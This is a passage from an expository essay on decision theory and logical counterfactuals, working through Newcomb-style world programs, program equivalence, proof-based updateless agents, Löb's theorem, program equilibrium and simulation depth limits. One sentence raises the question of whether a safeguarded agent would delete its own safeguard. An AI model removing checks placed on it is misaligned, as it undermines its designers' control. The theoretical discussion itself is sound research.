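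The usual version replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller one, and repeats this until the division is exact. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple, so that 8 becomes 2 when divided by 5, because 8 is 2 away from 10. Here is what each does with 5 and 8:

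| Version | Pairs of numbers along the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Division | (5, 8), (3, 5), (2, 3), (1, 2) | 1 |
| Subtraction | (5, 8), (5, 3), (2, 3), (2, 1), (1, 1) | 1 |
| Nearest multiple | (5, 8), (2, 5), (1, 2) | 1 |

Mathematicians call all of these Euclid's algorithm. But the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can carry it out, so it is also reasonable to call it a different algorithm. Whether two versions count as the same can even depend on the machine. On a Turing machine that writes the number 5 as five marks in a row, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the first two versions become the same program.

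Blass and colleagues think people judge sameness according to their purposes. Suppose a program has to compute f(g(x)), where g(x) is a long text. It could compute g(x) once and store it, or recompute g(x) every time f needs another character. The first way is faster, but the second needs much less memory. A programmer with plenty of time and memory may see no important difference. The difference is large for someone who wants to intervene on g, because the first program runs g once and the second may run it thousands of times.

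Chains of small changes cause more trouble. Quicksort, a sorting method, picks one element of a list as a pivot, puts smaller elements on one side and larger ones on the other, and sorts each side in the same way. Programmers often use the median of three elements as the first pivot. Using five elements instead of three seems too small a change to make a new algorithm, as does using seven instead of five. But if this continues until the pivot is the median of the whole list, finding it is about as hard as sorting the list, and few people would still call the result quicksort.

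If changing A() "everywhere" means spreading the change from each program to every program that is nearly the same, the change will eventually reach programs that nobody regards as copies of A(). To stop it, somebody has to draw a line between two programs that are nearly the same. A decision theorist might draw the line to separate the forecasts that would change with the agent's choice from those that wouldn't, but this is circular, because the override was supposed to be how we identify those forecasts.

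### The same output

The entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls two algorithms functionally equivalent when they give the same results for the same inputs, regardless of the steps they take. The rewritten copy in P() is functionally equivalent to the original by this definition.

Programmers often rely on functional equivalence. *Program Equivalence*, a set of computer-checked proofs about a small programming language, shows that replacing part of a program with an equivalent part never changes the program's behaviour. But this guarantee covers only ordinary runs, and the two equivalent sales-tax calculators responded differently to an intervention.

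For A(), the test is also far too easy to pass. A() takes no inputs, so any expression with the value 1 is functionally equivalent to it. That includes the number 1 on line 4. If every such expression becomes 2, line 4 turns into:

```
4  if forecast is 2 then box = 1000000
```

The forecast is 2, so the box receives 1,000,000. The agent then takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000. The override changed the forecast as intended, but it also changed the rule that uses the forecast to decide whether to fill the box. Exempting plain numbers from the override wouldn't always help, because the programmer might have compared the forecast with the output of a function that counts the closed boxes. *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* describes the same problem in arithmetic, where making 2 + 2 equal 5 changes the result of almost every sum.

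Giving A() an input makes accidental matches rarer. Suppose `A(x)` takes the amount in the open box and returns 1 if x is at most 10,000 and 2 otherwise. A function that always returns 1 is no longer equivalent to it. Now suppose P()'s programmer copied this rule but typed 20,000 instead of 10,000. With 1,000 in the open box, P() makes the right forecast by the right kind of comparison, but the copied rule still isn't the same function as `A(x)`, because the two return different values for 15,000.

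Inputs also make equivalence undecidable. Take any program Q and write these two functions:

```
function f(n):  return 1
function g(n):  run Q for n steps
                if Q has halted then return 2, otherwise return 1
```

Both functions always return an answer. They agree on every n exactly when Q never halts, so a general test for equivalence would solve the halting problem. An engineer may still settle a particular case by finding a proof.

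This suggests counting two functions as the same only when a chosen formal theory proves that they return the same output. A common choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A computer can list all the proofs in PA, so it will eventually confirm any equivalence that PA can prove. But PA can't prove some true equivalences. For example, if Q searches for a contradiction in PA and there is none, f and g always agree, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA can't prove that they do.

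When a function takes no inputs, however, requiring a proof doesn't help. PA can prove the result of any run that halts by going through the run step by step. It therefore proves that A() returns 1, so the number 1 on line 4 still counts as the same function.

| What counts as the same function | P()'s copy | The 1 on line 4 | Result of changing A() to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1,001,000 |
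| Same steps | Depends on who judges | Unchanged | 1,000 or 1,001,000 |
| Same output | Changed | Changed | 1,001,000 |
| Provably same output | Changed | Changed | 1,001,000 |

The program returns 1,000 only if somebody judges that a comparison and its mirror image are the same steps.

### Replacing A() in an equivalent program

Another approach is to rewrite the world program first, so that hidden copies of A() become explicit calls, and only then replace the calls. The LessWrong user reavowed, in *All of reavowed's Comments + Replies*, discusses this idea with another commenter. reavowed hoped that replacing parts of a program would avoid the need to assume contradictory facts, such as that A() returns 2 when it provably returns 1. The other commenter answered that the two problems are the same, because these statements are equivalent for an agent's program A and a larger program B:

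- PA proves that if A() = 1, then B() = 2.
- Some program C is provably equivalent to B and returns 2 after we replace every exact instance of A in C with 1.

The proof is short, provided that A() returns something and C uses A only by calling it. Start with the first statement and let C be this program:

```
if A() is 1 then return 2, otherwise return B()
```

If A() is 1, C returns 2, and by assumption B does too. If A() is anything else, C runs B. This argument can be formalized in PA, so C is provably equivalent to B. After the replacement, the test becomes 1 = 1, so C returns 2.

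For the other direction, start with a suitable C and call the altered version C1.

1. C1 halts and returns 2, so PA proves that it does.
2. C and C1 differ only in that C1 has a 1 wherever C calls A(). PA therefore proves that if A() = 1, C and C1 return the same value.
3. PA also proves that C and B return the same value.
4. Putting these together, PA proves that if A() = 1, then B() = 2.

reavowed objected that C could be almost anything. Let a be the value that A() really returns. Write B′ for a version of B in which some other program that returns a takes the place of every exact instance of A. Then choose any number x and let C be:

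```
return B′() + x * (A() - a)
```

The part in brackets is 0, so C is equivalent to B. Replacing A() with a different value makes that part nonzero, and x can then push the result anywhere. In the prediction program with the rewritten copy, a is 1 and an ordinary run returns 1,000,000. If we replace A() with 2, the results are:

| x | C before the replacement | C after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
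| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| −999,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

These numbers give no information about where A() appears in the prediction program. B′ is there to protect the real copies from the replacement.

The objection doesn't refute the equivalence. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever the second half is, an instance of the principle of explosion. Since PA proves that A() isn't 2, it also proves that if A() = 2, the world program returns 7, or any other number. The equivalence then guarantees a suitable C for each of those numbers, and reavowed's formula supplies one. So the commenter was right that the problems are the same, but reavowed was also right that an agent can't learn what would happen by replacing A() this way.

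### Replacing parts of the original program

reavowed then proposed a restriction. Instead of choosing any program equivalent to B, we must start with B itself and replace only those subprograms that are provably equivalent to A. This rules out the trick with x, because the original program contains no such term. And if B contains nothing equivalent to A, the replacement leaves B exactly as it was.

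The rule also finds P()'s rewritten copy. If we replace both that copy and A() with 2, the program returns 1,000, as functional decision theorists want.

But reavowed asked only whether replacing equivalent subprograms can produce a given result, without requiring us to replace all of them. Replacing only A() gives 1,001,000, replacing only P() gives 0, and replacing both gives 1,000. The rule must therefore require replacing all equivalent subprograms. Yet if we replace every subprogram that provably returns 1, we also replace the number on line 4, and the result goes back to 1,001,000.

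The rule can miss copies as well. Suppose P()'s programmer had used 10 and 20 in place of 1 and 2:

```
2  function P():  if 1000 < 1000000 then return 10, otherwise return 20
3  forecast = P()
4  if forecast is 10 then box = 1000000
```

P() still makes the same comparison, but it never returns 1, so it isn't equivalent to A() and the rule doesn't change it. A modeller could translate 10 into 1 and 20 into 2, as causal abstraction allows, but would then have to choose a translation. A compiler could hide the copy even more thoroughly by computing the forecast in advance and replacing lines 2 to 5 with `box = 1000000`, which leaves no forecast to replace.

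The other commenter asked what a subprogram would be in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. People can build computers out of these cells, and a program on such a computer is a pattern in the grid, not a passage in the code that updates it. reavowed accepted that recognising such a program is a deep problem but denied that the proposal had created it, because a functional decision theorist would have to recognise the program too. That is a fair defence against a functional decision theorist, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know which parts of the program to replace.

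### Proofs that make identification unnecessary

A program can sometimes cooperate with a copy of itself without checking whether it is a copy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts CliqueBot, which makes this check, with FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision seems to require the other's first.

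The reason is Löb's theorem. If PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so S would be true. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S, which gives both programs the proof they are looking for. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for DupocBot, a similar program that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate once that length is large enough.

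Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use proofs to choose an agent's action. They build on updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent asks what would follow if its algorithm selected each action. The proof-based version receives the text of the agent, A, and of its environment, E, and does this:

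```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o" then return a
return the first action
```

Suppose A() runs this procedure in the prediction program, and P() contains a rewritten copy that PA can prove equivalent. The best outcome is 1,001,000, which requires the forecast and the choice to differ. PA proves they are the same, so the procedure finds no proof that either action leads to 1,001,000. It then tries 1,000,000. If A() = 1, then P() returns 1 and the box is full, so the procedure finds a proof that taking one box leads to 1,000,000 and returns 1.

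Nobody had to find the copy first, because the proof has to go through whatever P() actually computes. The same proof works if P() returns 10 and 20. The number 1 on line 4 causes no trouble because the procedure doesn't replace anything.

The procedure can establish that no proof exists only with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a search will ever end. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not build a practical program. PA may also be too weak, especially if other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

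### An agent that always plays Low

The procedure can go badly wrong when it evaluates a different kind of agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent can play High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its program is a single instruction to play Low. The procedure searches for an action that gets 3. If it tries Med before High, it checks whether PA proves the statement "if the agent plays Med, it gets 3". PA proves that this agent never plays Med, so by explosion it also proves the "if" statement, and the procedure recommends Med.

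The same thing happens with the simple agent that always takes one box. PA proves that this agent never takes both, so it also proves that taking both would give 1,001,000. The procedure therefore recommends taking both boxes, but an agent that did so against an accurate predictor would get 1,000.

An agent that runs the procedure on itself is safe from this mistake. Such an agent can exist because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own full text. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, say Med. By explosion, PA would also prove that taking Med leads to the best outcome. The procedure looks for the best outcome first, so it would find this proof and return Med, unless it had already found a proof for another action.

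Returning Med would make PA's original theorem false, which is impossible if PA proves only truths. So the agent must have found a proof that another action leads to the best outcome. Because it takes that action, the first half of the "if" statement is true, and the agent does get the best outcome. The only other possibility is that PA doesn't rule out any of the actions, in which case explosion can't produce misleading proofs.

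The order of the search is essential to this argument. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that can take either 5 or 10 dollars. It looks for one proof about the value of each option and then takes the option that seems better. Suppose the agent knows that, for the 10, it will look for a proof that the option is worth 0 before trying any other value. Then it can talk itself into the worse choice:

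1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then PA proves that it doesn't take the 10, and so, by explosion, that taking the 10 gives 0.
3. The agent finds this proof first, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.

So if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, which is also used to show that two FairBots cooperate, PA then proves that the agent takes the 5. The agent therefore takes it and gets 5 dollars less than it could have.

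If the agent starts with the highest possible value instead, a misleading proof can only make the 10 look too good. The agent would then take the 10, contradicting PA's proof that it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for simple agents of this kind, no other search order guarantees the best result whatever the options are worth.

Vladimir Nesov suggested a different safeguard, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so it takes that action at once. As long as PA proves only truths, no such proof can exist, so the agent never has to do this. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a related agent chooses optimally with either safeguard. Still, Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent that deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do, and doesn't know whether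 such an agent would delete the safeguard if it could.

Both safeguards work by preventing PA from proving what the agent will do. They can't help with an agent whose program just plays Low, because PA can easily prove that it will. This is a serious limit if the procedure is meant to be a general operation on functions. An engineer can override the Low agent to return High and run the program, but the proof-based procedure gives no reliable answer about what would happen.

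### Obfuscated copies and 80 per cent copies

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a graph in which the algorithm A() has its own node, with arrows to everything that depends on its output. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies, the arrows would lead to both players' moves. An agent could then set the node to each action and follow the arrows. They ask how anyone would draw this graph from the programs alone, and whether it would still be possible if the opponent's program were in a foreign programming language or deliberately obfuscated.

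Somebody can identify a disguised copy of a program by finding a proof that it is equivalent to the original. But no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and a programmer who wants to hide a copy can make even the shortest proof very long. A program like DupocBot, which only searches for proofs up to a certain length, might then cooperate with a plain copy of itself and defect against a disguised one.

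Imperfect copies raise a different difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their game, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0:

| The agent's move | Opponent does the same (80%) | Opponent does the opposite (20%) | Average |
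|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

Cooperating is slightly better if the opponent's move follows the agent's. If the opponent's move is held fixed, defecting is always better by 1.

This is easy to handle if the opponent calls A() and then uses a random variable X to decide whether to reverse the answer. Overriding A() and leaving X alone gives the averages in the table. The proof-based procedure needs a small change, because no action guarantees a particular payoff. If E() computes the average over X instead of a single payoff, PA can prove that cooperating gives 1.6. Soares and Fallenstein want a general method that calculates expected payoffs on the assumption that A() returns a given action. But if A() certainly returns something else, that assumption has probability 0, and ordinary conditional probabilities given it are undefined.

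Many imperfect copies contain no X. For example, an opponent might have its own program that happens to agree with the agent's in 80 out of 100 different games. If we require the same output in every game, the opponent computes a different function, so its move stays fixed and the agent should defect. If we require the same output only in the present game, the opponent counts as a perfect copy if it agrees in that game and as no copy at all if it disagrees. Neither requirement takes the 80% rate of agreement into account.

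Soares and Fallenstein ask how changing one algorithm's output should affect others that correlate with it without referring to it, or that rely on a rough model of it. They aren't sure that the question has an answer. The predictor whose programmer typed 20,000 instead of 10,000 shows why. With 1,000 in the open box, both the predictor and the agent return 1. If asked what would have happened had the agent returned 2, one modeller might treat the predictor's rule as a copy of the agent's with a typo, and conclude that the predictor would have returned 2 as well. Another might treat the two rules as separate and conclude that the predictor would still have returned 1. Both modellers have read the whole program, but it doesn't determine which of them is right.

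## Functions overridden inside programs that simulate them

A predictor that has the agent's program as text doesn't need to call it or write its own version of it. It can pass the text to an interpreter, which is a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions. In this version of the prediction program, `text` holds an exact copy of the instruction inside A():

```
1  function A():  return 1
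2  text = "return 1"
3  function P():  return interpret(text)
4  forecast = P()
5  if forecast is 1 then box = 1000000
6  otherwise box = 0
7  a = A()
8  if a is 2 then return box + 1000
9  otherwise return box
```

Line 2 stores `return 1`, which the outer program treats as ordinary text. When line 4 calls P(), the interpreter reads that text as an instruction and returns 1.

| Change | forecast | a | Program returns |
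|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| A() overridden to return 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,001,000 |
| `text` fixed to "return 2" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both changes | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |

Overriding A() doesn't change this predictor's forecast, even though the predictor clearly runs the agent's algorithm, since it has the agent's own words.

### Two levels

The computer runs the nine-line outer program, and during line 4 the interpreter runs the program in `text`. Each program has its own table of names and what they refer to. Overriding A() changes the entry for A in the outer table, but the interpreter doesn't look up that entry because `text` doesn't mention A.

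If `text` were `return A()`, the forecast would depend on how the programmer had set up the interpreter. The interpreter would return 2 if it shared the outer program's table, which contains the override, and 1 if it had its own table with the original A().

The outer program can affect the inner one only through what it passes to it, such as the text, the inputs or a shared table. If line 2 copied the current definition of A(), an override would change the forecast only if it was made before line 2 ran. An engineer could also alter the interpreter so that every `return` gives 2, but this would change the result of every other program it runs.

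### Mocks that miss their target

Programmers run into the same problem when they test ordinary software. They often replace a function with a mock, a stand-in that returns a chosen value, so that testing an online shop doesn't charge anyone's card. In Python, the `patch` tool in *unittest.mock* installs a mock for the length of a test and then restores the original. According to its documentation, programmers should patch a function in the namespace, or table of names, where the code looks it up. Each Python file has its own namespace.

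In *I mocked in my test* (2022), reergymerej explains what happens when a programmer patches the wrong one. The file `foo` defines a function, `bar` uses it, and a test checks whether `bar` calls it:

1. The test imports `bar`, which in turn imports the function from `foo`.
2. `bar` now has its own entry for the function.
3. The test replaces the entry in `foo` with a mock.
4. `bar` looks up its own entry and calls the original function, so the test fails.

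Now suppose that the prediction program is split in the same way. A file called `agent` defines A(), a second file defines P(), and the main program gets its choice by calling `agent.A()`. A test patches `agent.A` to return 2:

| How P() finds A() | forecast | Program returns |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up `agent.A` at every call | 2 | 1,000 |
| Imported A by name before the patch | 1 | 1,001,000 |
| Imports A by name during the patch | 2 | 1,000 |

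In the last case, P()'s file keeps the mock after the test ends, because Python restores only the entry in `agent`. If the program then runs again, the forecast is 2, the agent takes one box, and the program returns 0.

A patch can also affect code that the test wasn't meant to change. In *Why your mock doesn't work*, Batchelder describes a test that replaces Python's function for listing files. Helper code that lists files may also get the mock, depending on how it imported the function. Batchelder recommends patching only the reference that the tested code uses. That suits small tests, but *Why does unittest.mock patch locally?* (2018) points out that a test of a whole system may use one dependency thousands of times.

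Languages also differ in how they look up names while a program runs:

```
function A():  return 1
function P():  return A()
function test():
    function A():  return 2
    return P()
```

Under lexical scope, a name refers to the definition visible where the programmer wrote the code, so `P()` uses the first `A()` and `test()` returns 1. Under dynamic scope, the name refers to the most recent definition still in force when the code runs, so `test()` returns 2. Python and most other modern languages use lexical scope. Tavares and colleagues describe OmegaC's `do`, which also rebinds names inside closures, as a variant of dynamic scope. Neither rule would change the characters stored in `text`.

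### An agent that simulates its options

So far the person making the intervention has stood outside the program. An agent can also make interventions itself, by running a copy of its world once for each option:

```
function A():
    for each option x, 1 and 2:
        value[x] = result of running world with A() overridden to return x
    return the option with the higher value
```

Suppose `world` is the text of the original prediction program, in which P() calls A(). Overriding A() to return 1 gives 1,000,000 and overriding it to return 2 gives 1,000, so the agent returns 1.

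The override must apply only to the simulated copy. Suppose the routine instead overrides A() in the real program and never restores it. The predictor calls A() first. The routine tests option 1, then option 2, and correctly returns 1, so the box receives 1,000,000. But A() is still set to 2 from the last test. When the program then calls A() to get the agent's actual choice, the call returns 2 (take both boxes) without evaluating the options, and the program returns 1,001,000.

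The override also keeps the simulation finite. Without it, the simulated A() would run the whole evaluation again, which would start another simulation, and so on.

This protection disappears if P() interprets a stored copy of A(). The agent starts to test option 1 by overriding A() in a simulated world. The override doesn't affect the stored copy, so the simulated predictor still interprets the full evaluation. That evaluation also starts by testing option 1, in another simulated world with another predictor. The simulations nest without end, and the agent never gets a value for option 1.

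If the agent also changes the simulated predictor's text to `return x`, the regress stops at once. The two options are again worth 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent takes one box. This works only because the agent knows where its world stores the text. (A predictor that inspects the text without running it would need different treatment.)

### Depth limits

When each agent's model refers to models of the others, the simplest way to stop the regress is to set a maximum depth. The programmer also supplies a guess, which the innermost level returns instead of starting another simulation. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes this as the basic approach.

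Suppose the interpreting predictor has a depth limit and the agent can override only A(), not the text. At every level, the forecast is the same for both options, so taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more. Every simulated agent therefore takes both, and so does the real one. As long as the real predictor simulates at least one full evaluation, it forecasts 2 and the program returns 1,000, whatever the innermost guess is.

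With other programs, the guess determines the outcome. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, discusses a program for the prisoner's dilemma that simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If one player submits this program first, the other player's best reply is a program that cooperates. But if both players submit it, the programs simulate each other forever. With a depth limit, both programs copy the guess returned at the innermost level, so both cooperate if it is "cooperate" and both defect if it is "defect", however deep the simulation goes.

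A depth limit is an override because it replaces the function at the innermost level with a constant. The agent tests an option to find out what would follow from it, but nobody chose the constant for that reason.

### Random stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaces the fixed limit with chance. The program, called the ε-grounded Fair Bot, takes its opponent's program as input:

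```
function Bot(opponent):
    with probability ε, return cooperate
    otherwise return opponent(Bot)
```

When two of these bots meet, there is a new chance ε of stopping before each simulation. If ε is 0.1, the chance of needing at least k simulations is 0.9 to the power k, which is about 35% for ten simulations and 1% for 44. This chance shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the bots finish with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01.

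The simulation that stops returns "cooperate", and each level above copies it, so the bots always cooperate with each other. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here, the simulations take the place of earlier rounds. Filan objects that the nested simulations are wasteful. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a compiler could choose the depth at random without running them, or even determine that the answer must be "cooperate".

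A smaller ε makes the bot slower but harder to exploit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. Against this bot, a program that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, averaging 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 2/3, the limit in Oesterheld's theorem. Only one of the two bots needs a chance of stopping.

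The ε-grounded Fair Bot also cooperates with DupocBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. PrudentBot, another proof-based program, also requires a proof that its opponent is likely enough to defect against a program that always defects. The ε-grounded Fair Bot's innermost guess makes it cooperate with such a program with probability ε, so a strict enough PrudentBot will defect against it.

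We can put the same idea into the prediction program by letting the agent and the predictor consult each other:

```
1  function A():  return P()
2  function P():  with probability 0.01 return 1, otherwise return A()
```

The guess on line 2 is 1, but it could just as well be 2. Here are the average results, with a depth limit of three levels for comparison:

| Remedy and guess | No change | A() overridden to return 1 | A() overridden to return 2 |
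|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit, guess 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Depth limit, guess 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Random stopping, guess 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |
| Random stopping, guess 2 | 1,000 | 990,000 | 1,000 |

The guess determines the result unless there is an override, in which case it matters only when the predictor stops before it calls A(). With random stopping, this happens 1% of the time. The forecast is always right in an ordinary run, but it can therefore be wrong about an agent whose output is overridden. The figures of 11,000 and 990,000 are the same as for Newcomb's predictor, who is right 99% of the time.

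### More than one simulation at a time

Random stopping can fail when each program has to run two others, as in a game with three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* considers programs that stop with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. Let q be the chance that such a program ever finishes. It finishes if it stops at once, or if both of its simulations finish:

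q = ε + (1 − ε)q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution is correct, for much the same reason that a recursive function is defined as its least fixed point. When ε is 0.1, the programs have an 11% chance of finishing. The agent that tests two options has the same problem if each simulated world contains a predictor that stops at random and otherwise simulates the agent.

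The paper's solution is to choose the depth before starting. All the programs receive the same list of random numbers, and each counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, but removes one or more numbers from the start of the list it passes on. The simulated programs then get a lower count, so the simulations must end. A simulated program can't detect that numbers are missing or that it is being simulated.

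The number of calls still grows quickly. With three players and a count of 10, a program starts more than a million simulations, but only 30 are different. Storing and reusing each result keeps the average running time finite. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a related arrangement in which all the agents watch one joint simulation of their situation. This simulation contains further simulations and has a small chance of failing at each level.

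### Inference inside inference

The programs so far simulate definite choices, but people usually have only a rough idea of what others will do and what others expect of them. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) argues that Bayes nets, which represent probabilities with a graph of variables, can't express this kind of reasoning about reasoning, while probabilistic programs can. In such a program, one agent's inference can call another's.

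In a standard example, Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés but can't communicate. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) gives a version with a depth limit:

- Bob at level 0 picks a café according to its popularity.
- Alice at level n picks a café by popularity, simulates Bob at level n − 1, and starts again if they disagree.
- Bob at level n does the same with a simulation of Alice at level n.

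Bob at level 0 uses the cafés' popularity once, and each later agent multiplies the probabilities by it again. Going up one level adds two agents, a Bob and an Alice, so Alice's odds at level n are the original odds raised to the power 2n. If 55% of people prefer the first café, she goes there with probability 60% at level 1, 69% at level 2 and 98% at level 10.

The innermost Bob adds only one of these factors, so an uncertain guess about him matters less as the depth increases. If we assume that he goes to the second café with probability 90%, Alice goes to the first café with probability 12% at level 1 and 83% at level 10. But if we assume that he is certain to go to the second café, Alice also goes there at every level, because every attempt to choose the first café ends in disagreement.

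*Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata* (Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari, 2024) lets the recursion stop at random. Bob simulates Alice with probability p and otherwise follows his own preference. The recursion may still never end, because Alice throws away about half of her attempts and so simulates Bob about twice for each answer. If he nearly always simulates her in return, new simulations start faster than old ones finish.

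Pontiggia and colleagues also want to check facts about a single level of nesting, such as how likely it is that Alice's outermost attempt fails because she and Bob disagree. The run may contain many nested calls to Alice, each with its own disagreements, and a widely used logic for describing runs can't express which call a disagreement belongs to, so they use a logic that can skip everything inside an inner call.

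Deep nesting also takes a lot of computation when the probabilities have to be estimated from random samples. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018) gives the example of a poker player who works out how her opponent will respond to a bet, while he tries to infer her hand. Reducing the average squared error to a hundredth of its size normally takes 100 times as many samples, but it takes 1,000 times as many with one inner level of inference and 10,000 times as many with two, even if the programmer divides the samples between levels in the best way. Rainforth found that existing languages in effect kept the number of inner samples fixed, which leaves an error that no number of outer samples can remove.

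The effect of intervening on Alice again depends on the level. Setting only the outermost Alice's choice to the second café doesn't change her simulation of Bob. Overriding the function so that every simulated Alice goes there makes Bob go there too at level 1 and above. But Bob at level 0 never simulates Alice, so he still prefers the first café.

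## Replacing an agent's source code in a world program

Overriding A() changes what the function returns but not its source code, so the override does not affect a predictor that interprets the source code. Source replacement changes the code itself. To find out what happens if the agent takes both boxes, we replace the agent's program in the world program with one that takes both boxes, then run the result.

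In the original prediction program, where P() calls A(), this gives the same figures as the override. Inserting `return 1` gives 1,000,000 and inserting `return 2` gives 1,000.

The main advantage of source replacement is that the altered world program is just another program, which can be run without the contradiction of supposing that `return 1` returns 2. This helps with the agent that always plays Low, for which the proof-based procedure wrongly recommended Med. Source replacement inserts programs that play High, Med and Low in turn, and gets results of 3, 2 and 1.

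### World programs from Wei Dai to reavowed

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent with program S, which receives an input and must choose an output. If S returns one output instead of another, every program that calls S receives the new output. Wei Dai calls this a computational consequence. The choice also has logical consequences for programs that never call S but contain something related to it. The relation can be partial, as when a program computes only the first bit of S's output or matches S's output on only some inputs.

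One of Wei Dai's world programs is about a coin toss. On heads, somebody asks the agent for 100. On tails, a predictor called Omega pays the agent 10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. In simplified form:

```
1  function world(coin):
2      balance = 100
3      if coin is heads and S("heads") is "pay" then balance = balance - 100
4      if coin is tails and Omega_Predict(S, "heads") is "pay" then balance = balance + 10000
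5      return balance
```

An agent that pays ends up with 0 on heads and, if Omega forecasts correctly, 10,100 on tails. That averages 5,050, compared with 100 for an agent that refuses.

Line 3 calls S, but line 4 passes S as an argument to Omega_Predict, whose code Wei Dai leaves out. Wei Dai's agent has to examine that code to judge how closely the forecast follows S's output. Under source replacement, line 4 would pass the new program instead. The forecast will be right if Omega_Predict runs whatever program it receives, but if it examines the text in some other way, the forecast depends on which text we inserted.

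Vladimir Nesov's post *Controlling Constant Programs* shows why replacing the agent's calls isn't always enough. In `world2()`, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a function called `agent2()` that returns the same value as `agent()` but otherwise doesn't resemble it. When a reader asked what was wrong with replacing the agent's call with each possible action and running the program, Nesov answered, "See world2()." Replacing the call to `agent()` doesn't change the forecast from `agent2()`, just as overriding A() didn't change P()'s rewritten copy, so taking both boxes always looks better by 1,000.

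Nesov concludes that the agent should work out what depends on its choice by proving statements about the world program, even if the problem already marks where the choice goes in. Otherwise, the agent may consider only the marked place and ignore the predictor.

In *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, reavowed makes replacement the basis of a decision procedure. The agent asks what would happen if an agent with a different algorithm were in its situation. For each possible action, it does the following:

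1. It writes a new decision function that takes this action in the present situation and otherwise calls the old function.
2. In its model of the world, it replaces every instance of itself with an agent that uses the new function.
3. It works out how good the resulting world is.

It then takes the action that gave the best world.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar agent and rejected it. They argued that the predictor forecasts what the real agent will do, so the agent would have to imagine a predictor that treats the real decision function as if it behaved like the new one. That brings back the impossible supposition. reavowed replies that the real function doesn't need to appear in the imagined world, because the predictor there forecasts the new agent, whose function somebody could write down and inspect.

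This answers the objection if the agent can find everything in its model that counts as an instance of itself, which is again the problem of finding copies. But reavowed's post only sketches the construction. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, according to the post, the agent takes one box only if it has certain beliefs about why somebody might be simulating it.

An answer to the post argues that some replacement is unavoidable. An agent that compares ten actions by running ten simulations knows that it will take only one of those actions. At least nine of the simulated worlds therefore can't contain the agent unchanged, because its program wouldn't choose the action being tested there.

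Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* separates problems in which an outside observer compares agents from those in which an agent with full knowledge of its source code considers its own decision. Source replacement suits the outside observer best, but the observer must still specify when the replacement happens. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma. An engineer who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, but one who can change only one agent after the copying should make that agent defect, since the other agent's program stays the same.

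### A predictor that reads the text

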